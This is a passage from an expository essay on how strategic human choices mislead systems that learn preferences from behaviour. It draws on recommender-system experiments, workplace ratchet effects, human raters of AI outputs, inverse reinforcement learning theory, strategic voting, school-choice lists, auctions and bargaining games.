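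The clicks are still a poor record of the user's tastes. This user has never clicked on a comedy, so if the platform decided to stop showing horror, it would use the record to predict that they would click on nothing. In fact they would click on about 20 of every 100 recommendations. Suppose instead that the platform starts to play down films it considers toxic, including most of the horror films the user enjoys. The user may switch to clicking only on comedies. Cen and colleagues show that in some such cases the platform expects to lose clicks from a change that would actually gain them.

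A more detailed set of user types doesn't necessarily help. A new type may resemble the strategic user's clicks more closely than the horror type does, but lead to a worse feed. The user then has to find some other way to get good recommendations, and the platform may end up with fewer clicks than before. More generally, even if the platform can describe almost any pattern of behaviour, a tiny change to its algorithm can make its predictions badly wrong. These results prove that bad cases exist, but don't show how common they are. Naive users don't cause this problem, because they respond to each film the same way under any algorithm.

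### The music-player experiment

Under the model, researchers should be able to detect strategic behavior without knowing users' true tastes, because a naive user behaves the same way whatever they believe about the algorithm and whether or not they expect later recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player that let them vary both beliefs without letting users choose the songs.

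The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed 657 of them, leaving out those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. At the start, they randomly gave each person one of two descriptions of the study. One said an algorithm would learn the person's tastes and then recommend music to them. The other said the study was about what the general population likes, and didn't mention recommendations. They call this the incentive condition.

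Everyone then used the player for two five-minute sessions. In the first, they were told to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group received the same instruction again. Another was told that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and the third was told that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. The player chose songs at random from 196 popular ones, so nobody's behaviour affected what they heard.

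The researchers counted how many songs each person liked or disliked, how often they skipped a song within five seconds, and how often they clicked other controls, such as pause. They also measured the average time spent on a song and how much that time varied.

People who had heard that the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard that it tracked listening time. The ratio is about 1.8, though the paper's abstract gives it as 1.9. People who got no new information fell in between, about three songs from either group. Listening times varied somewhat more in the group that had heard they mattered, as we would expect if people spent longer on songs they wanted more of and moved on quickly from the rest. That difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

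The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour. Compared with people who expected none, those who expected some

- liked or disliked 3.6 more songs,
- made 3.0 more fast skips,
- clicked 6.9 more times on the other controls, and
- spent roughly a fifth less time on each song.

They seem to have given up some enjoyment to get through more songs and give the algorithm more to learn from. The effect on likes and dislikes was about three times as large among people who used music recommendation services more than once a week as among those who used them less often. Frequent users have more practice and probably more to gain from good recommendations.

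### Were participants just being obliging?

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Telling someone that an algorithm uses likes comes close to asking them to press the like button. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why a demand effect can't be the main explanation.

The first reason is that each person saw only one description of the study, and neither description hinted at how the algorithm worked. Participants would have had trouble guessing that the researchers expected more clicks from people promised recommendations. The second is that people changed behaviour that nobody had mentioned. Those who heard about listening time pressed like and dislike on about three fewer songs than those who heard nothing new, which also suggests that people arrive already believing that likes matter on services such as Spotify.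 The third is that age groups responded differently to the promise of recommendations. People under 35 mostly skipped more, while older people mostly used the buttons more. This third reason is the weakest, since younger and older people might also differ in how they try to oblige researchers.

One result fits less well with self-interested planning. If people were shaping their own future recommendations, information about the algorithm should have affected those who expected recommendations more than those who didn't, but there was no strong evidence that it did. People with nothing to gain may have been acting from habits formed on real platforms, or they may have been willing to help the algorithm learn. In both cases they were responding to what they believed about the algorithm, so it would still be wrong to assume that their reactions depended only on the song.

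The experiment also does not show how misleading the choices were, because the researchers counted likes but did not check them against what people enjoyed. Someone who normally presses the button for half the songs they enjoy, and now presses it for all of them, gives the learner more information and no false information. The learner could still go wrong by treating a missing like as a sign of indifference, or by comparing likes gathered under two different algorithms.

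The study also has the limits of a short laboratory experiment that made small changes to wording. Participants learned how the algorithm worked just before they used it, while people on real platforms have to guess. Ten minutes of music can't show whether people would keep up the effort for months, or what they would do when the stakes are higher, as on a platform for finding work. The results are averages, so they don't show how many people acted strategically, and opposite changes in behaviour would have cancelled out. The study also didn't test whether acting strategically improved anyone's recommendations.

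### What people report doing

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it on the services they normally use. Some described choices that would mislead a system learning their tastes. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, in the hope of hearing more punk. Another doesn't mark some songs they like, because they may like only one song by that artist. A third clicks "like" on YouTube videos they don't enjoy and "dislike" on ones they do, trying to be "purposefully unpredictable". Others use private browsing or keep several accounts so that a link from a friend won't affect their recommendations.

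About 47 per cent of the replies clearly described acting strategically, 28 per cent did not, and 25 per cent were unclear. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the replies in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so these figures are rough. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to agree.

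*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) surveyed 591 people about TikTok and Netflix and found a larger share acting strategically, but it defined strategy loosely.

| | TikTok users | Netflix users |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the platform learns from their past activity | 90% | 93% |
| Rate items to get more or fewer like them | 53% | 54% |
| Scroll past unwanted items faster, or change how they treat other items | 51% | 31% |

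Platforms offer a thumbs-up button so that people can ask for more of the same. Someone who enjoys a video and presses the button for that reason is acting on a belief about how the system learns, but a system that takes the rating at face value will still correctly infer that they liked the video. So although the survey shows that most people know a system is learning from them and that many try to guide it, it doesn't show how many give ratings that conflict with their tastes.

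Some people try to change what others see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), earlier research found TikTok users following creators and sharing their videos to resist what they saw as the suppression of marginalised groups. The survey was small, but even a much lower share would matter for a system that uses one person's choices to predict another's.

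Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender of this kind. Most users like popular items and a minority likes niche ones. The system has a limited capacity to learn, so it learns the majority's tastes and recommends popular items to everyone. If enough majority users rate a niche item highly, the system starts to learn the minority's tastes too, and the minority gets better recommendations. But if majority users do this too much, the system will treat them as minority users and their own recommendations will get worse. The researchers also simulated such a campaign with records from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. In the simulation, most fans of the popular books added a niche title to their lists, and recommendations for readers with niche tastes improved with little loss of overall accuracy.

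In both cases, a high rating from a campaigner is evidence of how they want the system to treat other readers. A learner that takes it as evidence of the campaigner's own taste will be wrong, even though the campaign improves the recommendations.

### Reasons to expect little strategy

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) expect users to behave non-strategically "for the most part". In their view, a user who sees several recommendations will usually pick the one they like best at that moment, with some random noise. They think people's reasoning is far too limited to work out how a whole system of users, creators and algorithms will respond to them. They expect the strategic behaviour that does occur to be mostly friendly, such as fans trying to promote a favourite artist. They predict that users will act strategically less often as systems explain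 their recommendations and let users state their wishes directly. They expect creators and sellers to be more strategic than users, because they have to anticipate what their competitors will offer.

Part of the disagreement with Cen and colleagues is about what counts as "strategic". Boutilier and colleagues use the word for people who inflate ratings to promote an artist or give a system false answers about their tastes. But they call it ordinary planning when someone trusts the system to help and picks a track they don't like because it will lead to better ones by the same artist. The Blink-182 listener would probably count as a planner too. The label makes no difference for inferring preferences, because a learner that takes the choice as sincere will make the same mistake either way.

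Their expectation comes from a research agenda, not data, and the music-player experiment is evidence against it for simple ways of steering. Their point about limited reasoning is harder to dismiss, and evidence from workplaces supports it.

Users can also leave a misleading record without thinking about the algorithm. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what people interacted with, the recommender learned from those interactions, and people's feeds and engagement stayed different after the campaign ended. The paper notes that a well-designed campaign can also uncover tastes the system had missed, so some of the lasting change may have been an improvement.

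### Workers who hide how fast they can work

Employers learn from behaviour too. A warehouse manager who doesn't know how hard a job is may use workers' speed to set their targets. Suppose a worker can comfortably pack 100 items an hour, the target is 80, and the bonus is a dollar an hour for every 10 per cent above the target. At full speed, the worker earns an extra $2.50 an hour in the first month. If the company then raises the target to 100 for the next two months, the same speed earns no bonus. A worker who packs only 80 items an hour in the first month gets no bonus that month, but keeps the target at 80 and can earn the extra $2.50 an hour in both of the following months.

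When employers raise targets in response to good results, workers have a reason to hide their ability. Economists call this the ratchet effect. An employer who assumes the workers are going as fast as they can will think the job is harder than it is.

Cardella and Depew (2018), in *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, ran an experiment in which people did a real task and were paid for each unit they completed. The experiment produced strong evidence that workers held back because they expected high output to raise later demands on them.

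Results from real workplaces can be very different. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, persuaded a company to assign new warehouse workers at random to a scheme in which their current speed affected their future targets. Among 1,294 workers, those on the scheme slowed down by 0.1 per cent, indistinguishable from zero. A model of fully rational workers, fitted to the company's data, predicted a slowdown of at least 5.5 per cent. In another experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, the slowdown was 1.0 per cent.

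These workers did respond to money, since output had risen by 12.5 per cent when the company earlier added bonuses with fixed targets to its hourly pay. Fear of losing their jobs might have kept them from slowing down, so the researchers ran an online version in which nobody could be fired. Workers from the same warehouse did a task under either a copy of the company's scheme or a simplified one. They responded little to the copy but came very close to the rational prediction under the simplified scheme. Asked for the best way to work, 19 per cent of those on the copy mentioned the effect on later pay, compared with 44 per cent of those on the simplified scheme.

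The simple scheme differed in three ways. It stated the later consequences directly rather than through target rates, it didn't require workers to calculate how effort today would change what effort earned tomorrow, and it left out random variation that could distract them. In a further experiment with people recruited online, each of the three complications that the simple scheme avoided moved behaviour closer to that of workers who ignore the future.

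Workers who spotted the incentive online had also slowed down more in the warehouse. Most people on the company's scheme therefore seem not to have noticed that it gave them a reason to hold back, even after months of experience. Steering a recommender is much easier. A user can press a button to see fewer videos of some kind, and may notice the difference the same evening. This could explain why people respond to a music player after one sentence of instruction but hardly respond to a bonus scheme after ten months. It also suggests that a learner can't assume that even the same people will be equally strategic in every setting.

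### People who rate AI outputs

None of these studies observed people rating an AI system's answers, so they provide no direct evidence on whether such raters act strategically. Theoretical results show how much damage a single strategic rater could do, but they don't show that any such raters exist.

Raters probably differ in their incentives. Someone paid to compare answers may never use the resulting model, and so has little reason to steer it. They have more reason to give the verdict that whoever checks their work is likely to agree with. People who use a chatbot care how it behaves, but one verdict among millions barely affects a shared model. If the chatbot adapts to each user separately, their incentives are much closer to those of the listeners who expected recommendations.

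Research on users' ratings has also looked at a different problem. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study the verdicts that people give when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which is better. Their concern is carelessness, since users have no obligation to read either answer. They propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other, and seeing how often each user picks the stronger one. If careful judges would pick it with probability μ, they assume that a user picks it with probability

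1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2),

where η measures attentiveness, from 0 for someone who chooses at random to 1 for a careful judge. With μ at 0.7, a careful user picks the stronger model 70 per cent of the time and a careless one 50 per cent. A developer can then estimate η for each user and discard the verdicts of those who score low.

A strategic rater doesn't fit on this scale. Suppose a user keeps marking down good answers to steer the chatbot away from a style they dislike, and so picks the stronger model only 40 per cent of the time. No value of η from 0 to 1 gives that result. The closest is 0, so the filter would discard a deliberate rater as careless. If the weaker model had the disliked style instead, the same user might pick the stronger model 80 per cent of the time, and the filter would treat them as fully attentive.

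## How large are the errors when the strategy is ignored or misread?

The effect of misreading a choice depends on how the learner uses it. The voter in the earlier example values a win by A at 2, by B at 1 and by C at 0, but votes for B because A has no chance. A digital assistant has watched this voter in several elections under the same polls, taken each ballot at face value and concluded that the voter likes B best. The table shows how well the assistant would do four jobs.

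| Job | What the assistant does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next vote under the same polls | Predicts B | Correct |
| Predict the vote in a run-off between B and C | Predicts B | Correct |
| Predict the vote if A draws level with B and C falls behind | Predicts B | Wrong, because the voter switches to A |
| Choose the winner on the voter's behalf | Chooses B | The voter gets 1 instead of 2 |

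Testing the assistant on more elections with the same polls would check only the first job.

The loss in the last row can be small or almost total. If a voter values A at 1, B at s and C at 0, the voter loses 1 − s when an assistant elects B. The loss is 0.1 for a voter with s = 0.9, but 0.95 for a voter with s = 0.05, who barely prefers B to C. Both vote for B when A cannot win, so we can't tell from their ballots how large the loss would be.

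### How wrong a behavioural model can be

In their 2023 paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes a learner can make about people's behaviour and still infer the right preferences. Suppose a person with the true reward function R* behaves according to a rule g, while the learner assumes a different rule, f. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function R′ that fits the behaviour under f:

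f(R′) = g(R*).

The learner's model is robust to the mistake if every R′ that satisfies this equation is close enough to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of closeness. The looser one requires the same policies to be best under R′ and R*, while the stricter one requires all policies to be in the same order under both. The stricter standard matters when a system can't carry out the best policy, because it then needs the full order to choose among the rest.

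| Learner's model | Mistakes it tolerates if only the best policies matter | Mistakes it tolerates if the full order matters |
|---|---|---|
| People act optimally | None | None |
| People are noisily rational | Any, if people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| People trade reward against randomness (causal entropy) | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

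A learner that uses the noisily rational model will still find the best policy when a person makes some mistakes far more often than the model predicts, provided that the best action remains the most common one in every situation. A wrong β only scales the inferred rewards, so their order stays the same.

These guarantees require the learner to be right about what each action leads to and how much the person discounts future rewards. Skalse and Abate proved that an error in either can change which policies look best. They expected a nearly correct model of the environment to give nearly correct preferences, but had no proof.

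### Small errors about the environment

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that values all policies equally is 0.5 away from any that doesn't.

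We can work out the distance for the assistant's mistake by imagining that the voter could choose the winner directly. The true utilities are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the assistant has swapped the values of A and B.

1. Subtract the average from each set, since adding a constant to every option changes nothing. This gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1).
2. Divide each by its length, √2, so that the scale doesn't matter.
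3. Halve the distance between the two results, which is 1.

By this measure, the error is 0.5, the same as if the assistant had concluded that the voter didn't care who won.

Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in the learner's model of the environment can lead to a distance of about 0.5. Suppose a learner thinks an action is equally likely to have either of two results. If it adds 1,000 to the reward for one result and subtracts 1,000 from the other, the action's expected reward stays the same, so the person's behaviour gives it no reason to reject the change. But if the true odds are 51 to 49, the change adds 20 to the action's expected reward. Adding and subtracting a million would add 20,000. A slightly wrong discount rate can cause similar errors when rewards arrive at different times.

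Small departures in behaviour can be just as misleading. Suppose a noisily rational person with β = 1 chooses between two options whose utilities differ by 0.01. They choose the better one 50.25 per cent of the time. If a habit lowers that to 49.75 per cent, the learner infers the opposite preference, which is the largest possible error on this scale. But the person would lose only 0.01 in utility if the learner acted on that inference, so the error is serious only relative to the small difference between the options.

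These are all worst-case results. A model loses its guarantee if the learner could confuse even one pair of reward functions, even if the model would be right about nearly every real person. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the reward functions a learner may consider could remove many of these pairs. For instance, a learner that never considers rewards of a million would avoid the largest errors in the example above. But the restricted set must still include the person's actual reward function.

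### Do the theorems cover strategic choices?

A voter who backs B to stop C fits the noisily rational model, because voting for B is the best available action given how others will vote. The learner errs because it treats a vote for B as if it made B win. While the polls stay fixed, we can treat the other voters as part of the environment, so the learner has the wrong environment model and the theorem about such models applies.

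Restricting the reward functions doesn't always help. For this voter, the true reward function and the mistaken one are equally simple, and both depend only on who wins.

The theorems fit less well when people choose in order to influence the learner. Skalse and Abate assume that a person's behaviour follows from their preferences by a fixed rule, whatever the learner believes. A listener who skips songs to shape later recommendations would behave differently if the service learned differently, so g depends on f. We could treat the learner's beliefs as part of the listener's environment, but every update to the algorithm would then create a new environment. The theorems don't show that such choices are harmless or how large the errors would be.

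Even a learner with the right model of behaviour and of its training environment may go wrong in a new environment. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three standard models of behaviour can guarantee the best policies once actions have different effects from those in training. Only a change of starting point is always safe. Giving an assistant the power to choose the winner is unsafe because it changes the effects of actions. The assistant's action decides the result, whereas the voter's ballot could only influence it.

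### Many strategic voters, few deserted favourites

Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated that 63 to 85 per cent of voters in a Japanese general election were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent voted for someone other than their favourite, which they call misaligned voting. Earlier studies that reported 3 to 17 per cent "strategic voting" had actually measured misaligned voting.

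The two shares differ because a strategic voter is someone who considers which candidates might tie, and such voters often still vote for their favourite. In their 2010 working paper of the same name, Kawai and Watanabe describe the 175 districts they studied, where three or four candidates competed for one seat. On average, the second-placed candidate finished 28 percentage points ahead of the third. Most voters' favourite was one of the top two candidates, so they had no reason to vote for anyone else.

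The researchers could see only how each town or city had voted, not individual ballots, so they compared similar places in different districts. For example, two equally liberal towns might be in different districts, one conservative and one liberal, and each district might have a liberal, a centrist and a conservative candidate. Sincere voters would vote the same way in both towns. Strategic voters in the conservative district may decide that the liberal can't win and vote for the centrist instead. If similar towns vote differently depending on the rest of their district, that is evidence of strategic voting.

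Nobody recorded what the voters believed about the race, so the model assumes that voters in the same district share the same beliefs, that they consider ties between leading candidates at least as likely as ties involving trailing ones, and that nobody votes for the candidate they like least. Many combinations of beliefs and preferences satisfy these conditions, so the estimates are ranges.

The working paper also shows that strategic voters don't always desert a weak favourite. The Japan Communist Party averaged 7.7 per cent of the vote where it stood. The model estimates that it would have had between 8.4 and 10.2 per cent if everyone had voted sincerely, so its net loss was about 8 to 24 per cent of its supporters. Yet the same model classes at least three-quarters of voters as strategic, so many strategic Communists must have stayed, perhaps because they thought their candidate had some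 chance of a tie.

Spenkuch, in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, estimates that among German voters whose favourite is out of contention, about 35 per cent abandon that favourite. This is a share of a smaller group than the Japanese figure for misaligned voting, which is far lower, so the two are not directly comparable. If one voter in ten has a favourite with no chance, and 35 per cent of those voters abandon that favourite, only 3.5 per cent of all voters cast a misaligned vote.

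### How a few votes change many seats

If we took every Japanese ballot as sincere, we would be right about the favourite of at least 94 per cent of voters, by the working paper's estimates. But when Kawai and Watanabe simulated the election with everyone voting for their favourite, the Liberal Democratic Party, which had won 131 of the 175 seats, won between 20 and 45 fewer. We would therefore be wrong about which party was most popular in at least 20 or so districts.

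In a close race, a few strategic votes can make a learner infer the wrong favourite. Suppose B beats A by 49 per cent to 46, with C on 5, and 4 points of B's vote come from people who like C best. If everyone had voted sincerely, A would have won by 46 to 45. Only one voter in 25 voted strategically, but a learner that reads the totals as preferences wrongly identifies B as the district's favourite.

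These estimates depend on dividing voters into sincere and strategic types. *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (Spenkuch, 2018) tested the standard model of strategic voting against the idea that people vote to express support for a favourite. Neither could explain the main patterns in German elections, and voters didn't fall neatly into types. Someone may abandon a hopeless candidate in one election and stay loyal in another, so the share of "strategic voters" is best read as a summary of how people voted in a particular election.

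Unusual rules can make ballots much more misleading. In an ordinary winner-takes-all race, a vote for B at least rules out B as the voter's least favourite. Spenkuch's *Please don't vote for me* studied a German district that held a by-election in 2005 after a candidate died. The results everywhere else were already known, and a flaw in the system meant that a party could gain seats by receiving fewer votes, so its supporters had a reason to vote for someone else. A learner that treated their ballots as sincere could have ranked their favourite party last.

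### Reading the same school lists in different ways

Researchers who study school admissions can interpret the same ranked lists under several assumptions and compare the results. The simplest is truth-telling, which means that students list their favourite schools in order and like every unlisted school less. Under a weaker assumption, called undominated strategies, researchers trust the order of the listed schools but infer nothing about the unlisted ones. Under a third, called stability, they ignore the lists and assume, much as in the Staten Island study, that each student ends up at their favourite among the schools that would have admitted them.

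An example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose 100 students choose between an elite school and a local one, and the elite school admits only the 50 with high scores. Sixty students prefer the elite school, 30 with high scores and 30 with low scores. Of those 30 low scorers, 24 leave it off their lists because they have no chance of admission. Everyone else ranks both schools honestly.

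| Assumption | Estimated share who prefer the elite school |
|---|---|
| Truth-telling | 36% |
| Undominated strategies | Between 36% and 60% |
| Stability | 60% |

Stability gives the right answer because 30 of the 50 students who could get into the elite school went there, and the low scorers happened to have the same tastes. If only 10 of the low scorers had preferred it and 8 of them had left it off their lists, the true share would be 40 per cent. Stability would still give 60 per cent, while truth-telling would give 32, which is closer.

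The assumption about the order of the list can also fail, as it did for strategic families in Cambridge and for the Israeli graduates who ranked unfunded places above funded ones.

Gabrielle Fack, Julien Grenet and Yinghua He compared the assumptions on simulated applicants whose preferences they knew. The applicants responded sensibly either to a limit on the length of their lists or to a small cost for each extra school. Kamada and colleagues report that combining stability with undominated strategies recovered the true preferences in both cases, while assuming truth-telling did not. These results support the combined method when people are strategic in these ways, but real applicants may also be confused or afraid of disappointment.

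### How much the choice of assumption matters

Kamada and colleagues applied four assumptions to daycare applications in Bunkyo, a district of Tokyo where families can list up to five daycares. Two of the assumptions are versions of truth-telling. The strict version assumes that a family that lists fewer than five daycares has listed every one it would accept, while the weak version allows the family to stop early for other reasons. The third assumption, which fitted best, is that optimistic families still leave out daycares that seem out of reach. The fourth combines stability with undominated strategies.

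The table shows two measures of how strongly families appear to dislike distance under each assumption. A higher number means a stronger dislike, but numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Assumption | Straight-line distance | Logarithm of travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Strict truth-telling | 3.24 | 1.95 |
| Weak truth-telling | 3.40 | 3.93 |
| Truth-telling among daycares within reach | 3.45 | 3.95 |
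| Stability and undominated strategies | 3.66 | 1.89 |

With straight-line distance, the highest estimate is only 13 per cent above the lowest. With travel time, the highest estimate (3.93) is about twice the lowest (1.95). If the lower travel-time estimate is right, a family is about a quarter as likely to choose a daycare as an equally good one that takes half as long to reach, and if the higher one is right, about a fifteenth as likely.

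Strategy may explain less of this gap than it seems to. The two methods that give about 1.9 also model how much families value having no daycare place, while the two that give about 3.9 do not. Ignoring strategy could therefore cause smaller errors than a wrong assumption about something else, such as how travel time affects families or why they stop adding to their lists.

Some tests can help choose among the assumptions. Under weak truth-telling, a child's priority score should be unrelated to how competitive their first choice is. Kamada and colleagues found that children with higher scores tended to list more competitive daycares first, both in Bunkyo and in the city of Koriyama. This is evidence that families consider their chances of admission, unless those with higher scores prefer the more competitive daycares. Allowing for this behavior hardly changed the estimated dislike of distance,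 though, as the middle rows of the table show.

In Budapest, the main conclusion was the same whether or not researchers took students' lists at face value. Students there could rank as many secondary schools as they liked, but ranked only four on average. In *What Happens when Separate and Unequal School Districts Merge?*, Aue, Klein and Ortega (2020) estimated what students gain from choosing among schools in the whole city rather than only in their own district. When they assumed stability and undominated strategies, a combination that gave unbiased estimates in their simulations, the average gain was equivalent to having a school five kilometres closer to home. Most students also gained when the researchers took the lists at face value. The city has many more school places than students, so wider choice brought little extra competition under either reading of the lists.

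### What buyers are willing to pay

Nobody knows the true preferences of real voters and families, but the organisers of market experiments can set buyers' preferences by telling each buyer what a unit of some good is worth to them. The buyer earns the difference between that value and the price they pay. A sensible buyer bids less than the value in the hope of a bargain, so anyone who takes bids as values will underestimate how much buyers value the good.

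Qian and Yu (2026), in *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data via Entropic Risk-Sensitive* Utility Maximization, tried to recover these values from behaviour in more than 9,000 experimental markets. Buyers and sellers could keep revising their offers, and a trade took place whenever a bid met an asking price. The researchers worked in three steps:

1. They trained a model on past offers to simulate how other traders behave.
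2. They put an artificial buyer in the simulated market, gave it many different values, and trained it to bid well for each one.
3. They looked for the values that would make the artificial buyer bid most like the real people.

The estimates missed the true values by an average of 22.6 units of the experiments' currency, compared with 56.6 for the best rival method. This is unusually direct evidence that modelling strategy can make inferences about people more accurate. It doesn't show that the method would do as well outside the laboratory, where people may not know exactly what a good is worth to them.

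The researchers also found that modeling strategy can give misleading results if the model is based on the wrong attitude to risk. A cautious buyer bids close to the item's value to improve the chance of getting it, while a bolder buyer bids low and risks losing it. In their example, a bid of 90 could come from a cautious buyer with a value of 100 or a bold buyer with a value of 200. When the researchers assumed that buyers were cautious, they systematically underestimated the values. Assuming that buyers liked risk gave more accurate results.

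Such a mistake can also reverse the ranking of two buyers by how much they value the good. If the cautious buyer bids 95 and the bold one bids 90, their bids suggest that the cautious buyer values the good more, even though it is worth twice as much to the bold one. This error matters to a charity that uses bids to decide who needs the good most, though an auctioneer who only wants to predict the next bid can ignore it.

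### Offers with and without a veto

Bargaining experiments offer a simple way to separate generosity from strategy. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a second person accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second person rejects it, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the second person can't reject the division.

Suppose Adam has £10 to divide and cares only about his own money. He thinks that Eve is certain to accept £5, and that her chance of accepting falls by a fifth for each pound less. If he offers x pounds, up to 5, his expected earnings are

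(10 − x) · x ÷ 5.

| Offer | Chance that Eve accepts | Adam's expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| £2 | 40% | £3.20 |
| £3 | 60% | £4.20 |
| £4 | 80% | £4.80 |
| £5 | 100% | £5.00 |

Adam offers half, as someone who believes in equal shares would. A learner that took the offer as sincere would conclude that he prefers an even split. If we remove Eve's veto, he keeps all £10, while someone who believes in equal shares still gives £5.

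In experiments, people generally give less as dictators than they offer in the ultimatum game, but many still give something. The drop may reflect strategy and the remaining gift generosity, but a fall in the average doesn't show which individuals were strategic. Someone who offers £5 when the recipient can reject it and gives £2 when the recipient can't may also be following a sense of what is appropriate in each game.

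The gift may not reflect a pure preference either. Dictators may give partly for strategic reasons, because the experimenter can see what they do. The gift may also depend on the available options. When people can only give or keep, keeping everything is the meanest choice, and someone may give £2 to avoid it. If they could also take money from the other person, giving nothing would look moderate, and the same person might choose that. So removing the veto removes one reason to be strategic, but the choice still doesn't directly show what someone wants.

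### When an error reverses a ranking

The odds people face are a good guide to how often a sincere reading will get an order wrong. Take again the families choosing whether to list school a or school b first, with a 0.7 chance at b. Consider only those who prefer a, and suppose the value they put on b is spread evenly between nothing and the value of a. A family lists b first when

u(b) ÷ u(a) > chance at a ÷ 0.7.

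If the chance at a is 0.6, about 14 per cent of these families list b first, and a learner that assumes the lists are truthful gets those families' preferences wrong. This share rises to 71 per cent if the chance at a is 0.2, and to 100 per cent if there is no chance at a. When the chances at the two schools are equal, the learner makes no mistakes, however carefully the families plan.

The size of the error also depends on how many people face poor odds. Few Japanese voters had a favourite who was far behind, so few cast misleading ballots. But in Cambridge, misleading lists raised the apparent share of children who got their first choice from 72 to 83 per cent.

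Errors distort results more when they all point the same way. Random mistakes in people's lists tend to cancel out in an average, but strategic choices favour options that are easier to get, so popular schools look less popular than they are and weak candidates look weaker. Even one person's choices can distort a result, as with the rater who feigned an extreme preference.

The same data can therefore be good enough for one decision and misleading for another. Taking the lists at face value did not change the main conclusion in Budapest, but it halved the predicted effect of the Staten Island reform and got the sign wrong for the effect of a switch to deferred acceptance in Cambridge. That switch would have changed the odds families were responding to, and a learner that mistakes a response to the odds for a preference cannot predict what happens when the odds change.
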